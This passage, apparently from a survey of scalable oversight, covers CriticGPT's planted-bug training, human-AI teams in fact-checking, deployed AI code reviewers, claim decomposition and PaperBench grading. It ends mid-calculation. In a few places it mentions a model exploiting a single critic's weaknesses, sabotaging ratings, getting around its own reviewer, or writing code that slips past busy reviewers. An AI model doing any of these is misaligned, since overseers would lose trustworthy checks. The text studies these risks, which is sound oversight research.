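In 2024 McAleese and colleagues, an OpenAI team that again included Leike, trained a critic with RLHF, whereas the critics of 2022 had learned only by imitating labelers. Their model, CriticGPT, belongs to the GPT-4 family and reviews Python code written by ChatGPT. It receives a user's question and ChatGPT's answer, quotes the parts that look wrong, and comments on each.

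In the program that should open files only inside "/safedir", CriticGPT quoted the line that checks how the path begins and identified both security holes: similarly named directories and symbolic links. The specific fix it suggested, comparing the two paths directory by directory, would close only the first hole, because a link inside "/safedir" still has a path that looks safe. CriticGPT also flagged the program for opening files only for reading and for printing its error messages. McAleese and colleagues present the critique as catching a real vulnerability but overstating other problems, which leaves the reader to work out which comments matter.

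### Planting bugs to grade the critics

To train a critic with RLHF, people have to say which of several critiques is best. This is difficult for code. A rater may be unable to tell whether an obscure complaint is true, may prefer the critique with the better style, or may not notice that every critique missed the worst bug. Many answers also contain no serious bug, so critiques of them teach the critic little. McAleese and colleagues therefore paid contractors to put bugs into most of the code:

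1. A contractor edits an answer from ChatGPT to introduce a subtle bug. In one example, a function should return a list of `n` separate empty lists. The contractor changes it to `[[]] * n`, which repeats a single list `n` times, so that adding an item to one adds it to all of them.
2. The contractor describes the bug as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's code.
3. The contractor runs an existing critic on the code three times. If the critic finds the bug every time, the contractor is supposed to try a trickier one. The team didn't strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably more subtle.
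4. The same contractor compares three critiques by models and a fourth made from their own description. They rate each from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it mentions the planted bug, whether it misses other severe problems, and whether it contains nitpicks or invented bugs. They also rate how good it is overall.
5. The researchers fit a reward model to the overall ratings.
6. They train the critic against this reward model with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the model.

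The person comparing critiques in step 4 knows about at least one real bug and can check which critiques mention it. Contractors agreed much more on whether a critique mentioned the known bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. When they compared critiques of ordinary, poorly rated code without a bug description, they often disagreed about which was better. Critics trained only on such unmodified code did much worse, although the team checked this with GPT-4 as the judge, not people. The team suspects that the disagreement among raters led to a worse reward model.

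Planted bugs have the disadvantage of differing from those ChatGPT makes by itself. For comparison, McAleese and colleagues collected natural bugs from ChatGPT's training data, where an earlier rater had given the code a low score and pointed out a clear problem. The planted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to catch. (Mahmud later found the opposite for chip designs, but a program had inserted those bugs.) CriticGPT also learned not to report many types of error that were rarely planted.

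The natural bugs are also unrepresentative, since a person had already found each of them. The main reason to want a critic is to catch bugs that ChatGPT makes and raters overlook, and neither collection was designed to contain them.

### More real bugs, more invented ones

A critique with ten comments is more likely to mention a given bug than one with two, but it is also more likely to contain a false claim. Models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. Reinforcement learning made CriticGPT cautious. On natural bugs, its comments were correct more often than ChatGPT's, but it could also miss more bugs, partly because the team had trained it with less computation.

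To control this trade-off, McAleese and colleagues added a search. They force the critic to quote further passages and comment on them, collect 28 samples for each program, and keep the critique with the highest value of

$$\text{score} = r + \lambda n,$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $n$ is the number of passages the critique comments on, and $\lambda$ is a bonus for each. Suppose that a critique with two comments has a reward of 3.0 and one with five comments has a reward of 2.4. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the scores are 3.2 and 2.9, so the shorter critique wins. With $\lambda = 0.3$ they are 3.6 and 3.9, and the longer one wins. (The numbers are invented.) Developers can thus choose how aggressively the critic looks for problems without training it again. The version behind most of the results below commented on four passages on average.

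Nobody knows which setting would be best for training. A rater may penalize good code because of an invented bug or accept bad code because of a missed one. To compare these harms, the researchers would have had to collect separate RLHF data for each setting and train a model on it, which they considered too expensive.

### CriticGPT against paid reviewers

The human reviewers came from the pool of contractors who produced training data for ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review and could run the code and consult manuals. Other contractors then compared the critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

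On planted bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. Its lead on natural bugs was smaller:

| Critiques of code with natural bugs | Preference for the first | 69% interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a person | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| A person with CriticGPT against a person | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

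The nearly identical figures in the first and last rows can be confused. McAleese and colleagues' abstract gives 63% for CriticGPT against people, while OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), gives 63% for CriticGPT against ChatGPT.

The researchers read the human critiques to find out why they did badly. They thought the main reason was that people wrote shorter reviews, followed by gaps in knowledge, for example about a particular Python library, and then the difficulty of the bugs. Ordinary ChatGPT, prompted to write critiques, also caught many more planted bugs than the contractors did, so some of the models' advantage comes from listing more problems. McAleese and colleagues add that some people could surely outperform the models of the time.

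To find out how much the special training helped, OpenAI's researchers trained critics of several sizes and measured how often each missed a planted bug. By what they call a naive extrapolation, ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training computation to match CriticGPT running without its search procedure. Pre-training is the initial stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The figure applies only to planted bugs, which CriticGPT had practiced on and ChatGPT had not, so it probably overstates the benefit for naturally occurring ones.

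The team also looked for the gap that Saunders and colleagues had found in 2022, where a model's flaw score was more accurate than its critiques. They trained classifiers to predict whether someone had tampered with a program. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. McAleese and colleagues tentatively concluded that a classifier is not a good enough measure of what a model knows, and left the question open.

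### What the person adds

In a further experiment, contractors received CriticGPT's comments already filled in and could keep, edit or delete them, or add their own. They often deleted comments but added them less often. Their reviews were considerably more comprehensive than those of people working alone and had fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's, but they were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's critiques. The table also doesn't show that contractors preferred them, since the difference between 62.8% and 60.4% is well within the margin of error.

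The person therefore helped mostly by filtering out bugs that CriticGPT had invented. CriticGPT alone could invent fewer bugs only by writing fewer comments, and then it missed more real ones. When both kinds of error are counted, the teams did better than CriticGPT alone at any setting. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) write in *Human-AI Complementarity* that CriticGPT could not help a team exceed the AI's own performance. That is fair for finding real bugs, but it leaves out the reduction in invented ones, which would matter if raters' verdicts were used to train a model.

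Starting from a finished list may also have limited what the contractors added, because a person given a list is likely to check it and might find something that is not on it by reviewing the code first. Jain and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on an AI when they had to make their own decision before seeing its advice. McAleese and colleagues did not try having the contractors review the code before seeing the list.

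The CriticGPT researchers tested whether critiques help people choose the better of two programs, as raters do in RLHF. They took difficult competition problems, sampled ChatGPT many times to get one program that passed all the tests and one that failed, and gave contractors 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. The critiques did not help significantly. The researchers suspect the comparison was unfair because they had used a lot of computation to find each pair of programs and very little to write the critiques. The critic was also an early version without the search. Still, this was their most direct test of whether assistance improves preference judgments, and Saunders and colleagues had also found no clear benefit from model-written critiques in a test of this kind.

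Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, studied what people can contribute when a model is the better judge overall. Their fact-checking model judged whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, were accurate. It was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual raters. The researchers ran the model 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of runs that gave the most common verdict. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, the model was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of raters. Leaving those sentences to people raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%. That figure may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose the cutoff using the same sentences.

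They then gave raters different kinds of help on the uncertain sentences. Raters who saw the model's reasoning and verdict did better than unaided raters when the verdict was correct and worse when it was wrong. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also warns of this risk, because a rater who always defers to a persuasive explanation adds nothing. When raters saw only search results and quotations from web pages, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the model was right and did not fall where it was wrong. With this help, the combined accuracy of people and model reached 91.3%.

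Practice may explain some of the last improvement, because raters from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, unaided raters with more experience brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%. The quotations no longer helped them significantly, and seeing the model's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

CriticGPT's comments resemble judgments with reasons more than evidence. If the fact-checking results carry over to code, critics might help more by suggesting a test a person can run, such as trying the program on a file in "/safedir_private".

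Jain and colleagues give further reasons to keep people involved. A model trained against a single critic could learn to exploit that critic's weaknesses, which people may not share. A capable model might also sabotage the ratings it gives. These arguments concern future systems, and neither experiment tested them.

### Errors in "flawless" answers

Answers that a contractor had already rated "flawless" provide stronger evidence that a critic could improve training data. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT, without the search, on a large share of such answers in ChatGPT's training data. Most of these answers were not about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the contractor found that the critique had identified a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. A second contractor rating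 "flawless" answers without a critique gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

These percentages do not show that critiques made reviewers four times as good at finding errors, because the 6% comes from "flawless" answers in general and the 24% only from answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Suppose CriticGPT flagged a quarter of all the answers, including every one that a second contractor would have marked down without help. Reviewers would then have marked down 24% of the flagged answers even if they had learned nothing from the text of the critiques. In that case CriticGPT would still be useful for deciding which answers to check again. Some reviewers may also have accepted a false complaint, as OpenAI says its trainers sometimes did.

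### Whether the assisted judgments trained ChatGPT

Even a large improvement in the ratings would not prove that the next model gets better. McAleese and colleagues write that the ideal experiment would train one model on assisted judgments and another on unassisted ones, then compare the code the two models write. They did not run it because of the cost. They assumed that catching more bugs leads to better training data, but noted that it might not, because a critic can introduce a consistent bias of its own. If a critic objects to every program that prints its error messages, for example, raters may mark such programs down, and the reward model will learn to do the same.

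In its June 2024 announcement, OpenAI wrote that it was "beginning the work to integrate" models like CriticGPT into the process its trainers use to rate answers, and that it planned to scale the work up. OpenAI has since said little about what came of these plans.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) give the most specific later account in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. Trębacz had worked on CriticGPT, and the group had built OpenAI's newer code reviewer, which engineers use in their daily work. They write that CriticGPT shaped their methods but "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice" because it was designed for simpler tasks. They also write that when OpenAI trains models to write code, it relies on automated checks meant to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if that means more false alarms. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz described an opportunity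 to use people's responses to the newer reviewer as extra training signals for recursive reward modeling, but she did not say that OpenAI had done so.

In the system card it published with GPT-5, OpenAI lists information from "human trainers and researchers" among the training data, and OpenAI (2026) uses much the same wording for GPT-5.5. Neither description explains whether the trainers had a critic's help. In its *OpenAI Transparency Report*, Stanford CRFM, a research center, scored OpenAI 0 on disclosure of how it acquired the data for two other models, o3 and o4-mini.

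OpenAI does not say in any of these sources that it trained a later ChatGPT model on judgments made with CriticGPT's help. The remark about deployment seems to concern code review for engineers, not the rating of answers. OpenAI may still have trained a model this way without announcing it.

On the published evidence, CriticGPT meets the same two conditions for full recursion as the critics of 2022: it was trained on human feedback, and its comments informed human judgments. McAleese and colleagues call critiques "only the first step" of recursive reward modeling and say they don't know when a second would be appropriate. Their material may not have required a second step, since the answers in the training data averaged fewer than 400 tokens and the researchers did not study programs in several files or bugs spread over many lines.

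### Critics trained without human raters

Researchers have since trained more critics of code, often with tests in place of human judgments. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues have the critic write several critiques of the same program, and a second model makes one revision for each. If $R_i$ is 1 when revision $i$ passes and 0 when it fails, critique $i$ receives the training signal

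$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the rewards in the group and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. If two of eight revisions pass, $\mu$ is 0.25 and $\sigma$ is about 0.43. The two successful critiques then receive about +1.73 each and the other six about −0.58. If all eight fail, none of the critiques is better than the rest, and the critic learns nothing from that program.

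Xie and colleagues tested the critic on competition problems with Qwen2.5-Coder, an openly available model, writing and revising the programs. All figures are percentages of the whole set of problems:

| Critic | Wrong programs fixed | Correct programs broken | Correct after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7.88% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder without further training | 2.30% | 1.82% | 8.36% |
| After imitating good critiques | 3.52% | 3.03% | 8.36% |
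| After reinforcement learning as well | 4.73% | 0.85% | 11.76% |

The column of broken programs shows the harm done by bad advice, as the invented bugs did for CriticGPT. The critic trained only by imitation led to more repairs than the untrained one, but it also led to enough additional breakage that the final share of correct programs was the same. Initially, 7.88% of programs were correct, and revisions based on this critic's advice broke more than a third of them (3.03 percentage points). After reinforcement learning, revisions broke only about a ninth of the initially correct programs, and the number of repairs rose. Three rounds of critique and revision brought the share of correct programs to 15.15%. These gains do not show that the comments had become more truthful, since a false comment that happens to prompt a successful rewrite earns the same reward as an accurate one.

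*Critique-Coder* (2025) uses reinforcement learning on critique tasks to train models that write code themselves, again with automatic rules to calculate the rewards. The critics in *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) are small models that advise larger coding agents, which work on software over many steps. These critics point out errors, give high-level feedback and warn an agent about its budget. They learned first by imitating critiques from Claude Opus 4.6, then by direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs without a separate reward model. Claude Opus 4.6 also supplied the preferences. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from software projects, the critics' advice increased six agents' solve rates by 5.6% to 16.0%.

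## AI code review in everyday use, 2025 and 2026

AI critics of code have also become commercial products that review pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Traditionally, another programmer reviews a pull request before someone merges it into the shared version. An AI reviewer comments on particular lines, and the programmer who wrote the change decides whether to act on the comments. These programmers want to finish their software, whereas the contractors who worked with CriticGPT were paid to judge code.

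### OpenAI's reviewer

OpenAI trained its reviewer as part of its Codex coding models. According to Trębacz and colleagues, by late 2025 the reviewer was checking every pull request inside the company and more than 100,000 a day from outside users.

CriticGPT received only a question and an answer. The newer reviewer can open all of a project's files (its repository) and run code. This helps because a change can look correct and still break something elsewhere. For example, if a programmer makes a function return a list instead of a single number, code that calls the function from another file may break. GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when OpenAI gave it access to the repository and let it run code. Dedicated training improved the results further.

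Inside OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely on its own, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% of its comments on pull requests by people.

Trębacz and colleagues consider these rates similar enough to suggest that the reviewer still works on model-written code. They watch the comparison because the same underlying model writes and reviews the code, and it might learn to get around its own checks. But the comparison can't detect a blind spot that the writer and the reviewer share, because the reviewer makes no comment and the rate stays the same.

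Another test measured how many known problems the reviewer found with different amounts of computation. The reviewer caught a large share of the serious ones with a small fraction of the computation needed to write the code. This supports the 2018 assumption that evaluation is easier than production, although the reviewer's performance dropped faster on model-written code when it had less computation. The known problems came from an earlier reviewer's comments that people had confirmed, so the test leaves out anything the earlier reviewer missed.

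### Why a deployed reviewer holds back

OpenAI tuned the reviewer to make fewer comments, accepting somewhat lower recall (the share of real bugs it catches) in exchange for higher precision (the share of its comments that are correct).

Suppose that 5% of changes contain a bug and that a reviewer makes at most one comment per change. Of 1,000 changes, 50 have a bug and 950 don't. Two reviewers with invented error rates would then perform as follows:

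| | Sensitive reviewer | Cautious reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 50% |
| Share of clean changes wrongly flagged | 10% | 1% |
| Bugs caught | 40 | 25 |
| False alarms | 95 | 9.5 |
| False alarms per bug caught | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Precision | 30% | 72% |

With 19 clean changes for every buggy one, a false-alarm rate of 10% means most of the sensitive reviewer's comments are wrong. It catches 15 more bugs than the cautious reviewer but raises about 86 more false alarms, or nearly six for each additional bug.

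Whether the extra bugs are worth it depends on what they cost. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as

$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{check}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}},$$

where $C_{\text{saved}}$ is the cost avoided by catching the bug, $C_{\text{check}}$ is the cost of checking the comment, and $C_{\text{false alarm}}$ is the further damage from a wrong one. Say that checking a comment takes 15 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. If catching a bug saves an hour, the cautious reviewer saves the team about 15 hours over the 1,000 changes, while the sensitive reviewer costs it almost 10. The sensitive reviewer becomes the better choice once catching a bug saves a little over two and a half hours, which could easily be true of software that handles payments.

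The calculation assumes that programmers keep reading the comments. Trębacz and colleagues argue that people bypass a slow or noisy tool, which then catches nothing. They call their own balance an "opinionated guess" and let teams adjust it with written instructions.

False alarms mattered less for CriticGPT, a research critic, because its contractors deleted invented bugs as part of their job. They also matter less in the automatic checks that OpenAI uses to train models to write code, because no programmer has to read them. A training checker can use extra information about the task, whereas a deployed reviewer often has to guess what the programmer intended. OpenAI advises against using one checker for both training and deployed review, because a model trained to satisfy an oversensitive checker may learn to write overly cautious code, which makes the later review harder.

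Anthropic set similar priorities for the reviewer in its coding tool, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's documentation, several agents look for different kinds of bugs, and a later step checks each suspected bug against how the code behaves. By default the reviewer looks for bugs that would break software in use and ignores formatting. It cannot approve or block a change. A review costs $15 to $25 on average. Programmers can also run a version on their own machines and choose between a few confident findings and broader coverage.

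Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that, in the company's own use, the AI reviewer found problems in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines and 31% of those with fewer than 50. InfoQ (2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company adopted the tool. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but the true error rate could be higher, since an engineer can ignore a wrong comment without marking it.

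### How often developers accept the comments

Independent studies of public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, report acceptance rates from about 1% to 73%. The rates vary partly because the tools differ and partly because the studies define acceptance differently.

Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, studied older AI reviewers, mostly built on OpenAI models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations. They used language models to judge whether later changes to the code addressed each comment. The best tool commented on specific blocks of code, and developers addressed 19.2% of its comments. Tools that commented on a whole file at once did much worse.

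*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined comments that proposed replacement code in 300 projects, with data up to November 2025. It counted a suggestion as adopted if the pull request was merged and the final code was closer to the suggestion than to the original. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied 54,713 comments by three products and used a looser measure, which was whether someone on the project had marked the discussion as resolved.

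| Source | What counted as acceptance | AI comments | Human comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | A later change addressed the comment | 0.9–19.2% | 60% |
| Zhong and colleagues | The merged code followed the suggestion | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | The author changed the code | 52.7% | – |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Someone marked the discussion as resolved | 54.8–72.9% | – |

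The last measure is the weakest evidence that a comment was useful. Anthropic's documentation, for example, tells programmers to resolve a discussion to dismiss a finding without changing the code. It can also miss accepted comments. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 unresolved discussions in which developers had replied, and in 114 the developer had accepted the comment. In another 112 the developer explained that the code was meant to work that way, and in 67 the AI reviewer was wrong. In one case a reviewer warned about unsafe input, and the developer replied that the check was four lines above.

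In Zhong and colleagues' data, AI reviewers' suggestions were adopted at a lower rate than people's, but about as many were adopted in total, roughly 14,500 from each group. AI reviewers made 88,011 suggestions and people made 25,673, so developers had to consider more than three times as many from AI reviewers to adopt a similar number. Some of the difference in rates may be social, because it is easier to ignore a program than a colleague.

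Cynthia and colleagues also cite a different kind of figure from Google, where programmers addressed 7.5% of all review comments using edits suggested by a machine-learning tool.

None of these rates measures how many bugs the reviewers missed. A tool that made one obvious and correct comment a month would have an acceptance rate of 100%.

### More code than people can review

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged per month within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so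 it is uncertain how much of the increase AI caused. The paper's main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of about 1.5.

Across the company, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with at least one comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

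The median human reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment. The company handled the remaining growth mostly with AI reviewers, and later with automatic approval for some changes.

He and colleagues then looked for signs that quality had suffered. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%, but this is a weak measure of quality because a team that approves changes more easily can keep merging them even if they get worse. Reverts, which undo merged changes, are more informative, and their share of all pull requests declined slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, since reverts should have become more common if the new process had let through many bugs that quickly broke the product.

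Slower damage could still have gone unnoticed. A program that opens files in "/safedir_private" by mistake works normally until someone exploits the security hole, and developers have no reason to revert it before then. Reverts can also become a smaller share of pull requests while their number rises. By He and colleagues' estimate, reverts per developer increased 1.4 times with AI use, while all pull requests increased 1.8 times.

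The researchers also checked whether developers soon had to fix their AI-written changes. In the two weeks after such a change, the developer was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. But the data did not show which files each pull request changed, so nobody could match fixes to the changes they repaired. The flat rates could mean that AI reviewers catch the bugs that people used to catch, that human reviewers never caught many of these bugs, or that the bugs had not surfaced yet.

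Trębacz and colleagues say that merged changes at OpenAI have needed fewer follow-up fixes since the reviewer was introduced, but give no numbers. They call over-reliance a serious risk, because teams may treat a review without comments as a guarantee. In the example above, the cautious reviewer passes about 965 changes without comment, 25 of which have a bug. A change that passes without comment therefore has a 2.6% chance of having a bug, down from 5% before review.

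The company in He and colleagues' study gave its developers unlimited access to AI tools and may not be typical. Evidence from elsewhere also suggests that people review less AI-written code, though with many exceptions:

- *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organizations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests throughout the period, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. For developers who ran fleets of agents, the rate dropped below 30%, although it had been only about 50% for the same group in early 2024.
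- *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular projects. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment.
- Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, compared pull requests that had only AI reviewers with ones that had only human reviewers. Developers merged 45.2% of the first group and 68.4% of the second. The authors blame noisy AI comments for part of the gap, but they examined comments only on abandoned pull requests, and people may not have bothered to review changes that already looked hopeless.

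Studies also disagree about how much effort AI-written code requires. At He and colleagues' company, pull requests labeled as AI-written took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. In the open-source projects covered by *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), agent-written pull requests merged faster than human ones, but those from most agents drew more comments. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that even studies using the same dataset reach opposite conclusions about acceptance and review effort, depending on which agents and projects they include.

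### Whether the reviews train the next model

When a programmer decides whether to accept a change after seeing an AI reviewer's comments, they make the kind of assisted judgment that recursive reward modeling needs. A company that used these decisions to train the model that writes the code would meet the third condition for full recursion. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said publicly that it does this.

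Anthropic comes closest to describing a feedback loop. Each comment from its AI reviewer has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. After the pull request merges, the company collects the votes and uses them "to tune the reviewer", which could mean training the model or only changing its instructions. Anthropic does not mention using the votes to improve the model that writes the code.

At OpenAI the two roles are harder to separate, because the same Codex model learns to write code and to review it. Skills it learns as a reviewer may carry over to writing code. But this is different from rewarding the writer when a person approves its code after reading the reviewer's comments. Trębacz and colleagues say they monitor how well the reviewer grades code by Codex, but they don't say that these grades serve as rewards. In Trębacz's talk, training on programmers' responses was still only an idea.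 Developers of coding models also need such data less because they can reward code for passing unit tests, which requires no human judgment.

The decisions would be hard to learn from in any case. At He and colleagues' company, people approved about half of all pull requests without writing a comment, and the data doesn't show how carefully they had read the code or the AI reviewer's remarks. A model rewarded for every merge would learn to write code that gets past a busy reviewer. Ordinary RLHF has the same weakness, which the helper was supposed to correct.

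## Splitting the verdict into claims and criteria

The most common kind of task decomposition for evaluation replaces a single overall verdict with a list of small questions. A judge, usually a language model, answers each question separately, and a formula combines the answers into a score. This is much simpler than the 2018 proposal because it uses at most one level of helpers. The questions can come from the factual claims in the answer being evaluated, which the judge checks one by one, or from a rubric, which lists criteria for a good answer.

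### Checking an answer claim by claim

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked language models for short biographies and measured how much of each was true. A sentence by ChatGPT contained 4.4 facts on average, and about 40% of the sentences mixed facts that held up with ones that did not. A single verdict per sentence would have hidden this, so they used smaller units:

1. A model writes a biography of somebody who has a Wikipedia page.
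2. An annotator breaks it into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. To save time, annotators revised a list that another model had drafted.
3. A different annotator looks for each fact in Wikipedia and labels it as supported, not supported or irrelevant.

The score of an answer $y$ is the share of its facts that the source supports. If $\mathcal{A}_y$ is the list of facts and $C$ is the source,

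$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_y|} \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}_y} \mathbb{1}[C \text{ supports } a].$$

A biography with 30 facts, 21 of them in Wikipedia, scores 70%. ChatGPT averaged 58%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, averaged 71.5%. These models are long out of date, but the method is still in use.

Checking one biography by hand cost about $4, so Min and colleagues built an automatic version in which models split the text and check each fact against passages retrieved from Wikipedia. Its overall scores were within 2 percentage points of the human ones, and it rated 6,500 biographies that would have cost $26,000 to check by hand. Individual labels can be wrong more often than the overall scores suggest, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel in the average. *Reasoning-CV* (2025) lists several other methods that split a text and then check the parts, including SAFE,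 a search-augmented evaluator from 2024.

The formula assumes that the source is enough to verify or refute every fact, that the source does not contradict itself, and that all facts matter equally, so a wrong date lowers the score as much as a wrong profession. The formula also doesn't penalize omissions. The 2021 summary of Barack Obama's memoir that never mentioned his presidency could have had a perfect score. Refusals are left out of the score too. ChatGPT declined to answer 14.2% of the requests, and if each refusal had counted as zero, its score would have been 50.0% instead of 58.3%.

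### When the split changes the meaning

A model might split the sentence "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes, both in physics" into "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes" and "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in physics." Both parts are true, but the original sentence is false because her second prize was in chemistry. *Reasoning-CV* warns about such errors, which give the wrong verdict on the whole even when every part is checked correctly.

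Leaving a complicated claim whole is also risky. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports a recurring mistake of treating a statement with several parts as a single unit and accepting it on evidence for only some of them. A checker that finds evidence of Curie's physics prize might approve the whole sentence.

Studies disagree about whether splitting improves accuracy. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) cites earlier work that found no consistent benefit across texts of different lengths and checkers of different strengths. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Splitting helped considerably when people had marked the evidence for each part separately and the verdicts on the parts were reliable. When the evidence was marked only for the whole claim, or the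 verdicts were noisy, splitting helped less and sometimes reduced accuracy. Outside experiments, a checker has to find the evidence for each part itself, so the favorable conditions may be uncommon.

### What people do with checked claims

These methods let a model give the verdict. Jain and colleagues instead used a fact-checking model to help human raters, and it also works claim by claim. It breaks a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains what they imply for each claim, and rates first the claims and then the sentence. The researchers could choose which parts of this output to show raters. They compared nine kinds of help with no help, using a separate group of about 70 raters for each. The table gives some results for sentences on which the model had low confidence.

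| What raters saw | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (not a significant change) |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts on each claim | 86% | Significantly worse than no help |
| Two full reports arguing for opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

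Splitting the sentence did not protect raters from the model's mistakes, and the claim-by-claim reasoning and verdicts brought no significant improvement overall. The instructions had warned raters several times that the summary and evidence could be misleading. Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotations may have been useful even when the model drew the wrong conclusion from them. The two opposing reports, which resemble a debate with one turn per side, prevented over-reliance but also removed the benefit. Raters may have ignored these reports.

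In this study people gave the final verdict, as recursive reward modeling requires, but their ratings did not train another model.

### A tree with 8,316 leaves

A rubric starts from the task, so it can list what an answer should contain and reveal omissions that a check of the answer's claims cannot find. The most elaborate example is *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built at OpenAI. An AI agent receives a published machine-learning paper and has to write code that reproduces its results, without looking at the original code. Grading one attempt by hand can take an expert tens of hours.

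For each of 20 papers, two research engineers drafted a tree of requirements that the agents never see. Colleagues reviewed the draft, and one of the paper's authors then corrected and approved it. This took several weeks per paper. The engineers kept splitting requirements until an expert who knew the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes. The trees have 8,316 leaves (requirements that are not split further), with between 69 and 1,963 per paper. Each leaf is used to check whether some part of the code looks correct, whether an experiment ran, or whether a result matches the paper.

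A leaf scores 1 if the submission meets the requirement and 0 if it does not. Every requirement also has a weight for its importance compared with its siblings. If a node's children have scores $s_i$ and weights $w_i$, its own score is

$$s = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

In this invented example, the weights are in parentheses:

| Branch | Leaf | Leaf score | Branch score |
|---|---|---|---|
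| Method implemented (2) | New training method (3) | 1 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| | Older method for comparison (1) | 0 | |
| Experiments run (1) | All runs finished (1) | 1 | 1 |
| Results match (2) | Main finding (3) | 0 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| | Secondary finding (1) | 1 | |

The final score is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.75 + 1 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.25}{5} = 0.6,$$

or 60%. The main finding counts for 2/5 × 3/4, or 30% of the total. A submission that met every other requirement would score 70% without reproducing the result that made the paper worth publishing. Starace and colleagues wanted partial credit so that the benchmark would register gradual improvement. In early 2025 the best agent in their main experiment, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%.

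A language model grades each leaf using the paper, the requirement and the most relevant files from the submission. To test this judge, the researchers compared its verdicts, leaf by leaf, with those of people who graded attempts at five papers by hand. OpenAI's o3-mini was right about 83% of the time and cost roughly $66 per submission. The larger o1 was right 84% of the time and cost $830. The researchers estimated that hiring an expert would have cost about $1,200.

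An error rate of 17% can distort the final score even if the judge has no tendency to be lenient. Suppose it misgrades 17% of the leaves that should pass and 17% of those that should fail. A submission that deserves 21% would then receive

$$0.21 \times 0.83 + 0.79 \times 0.17 \approx 0.31,$$

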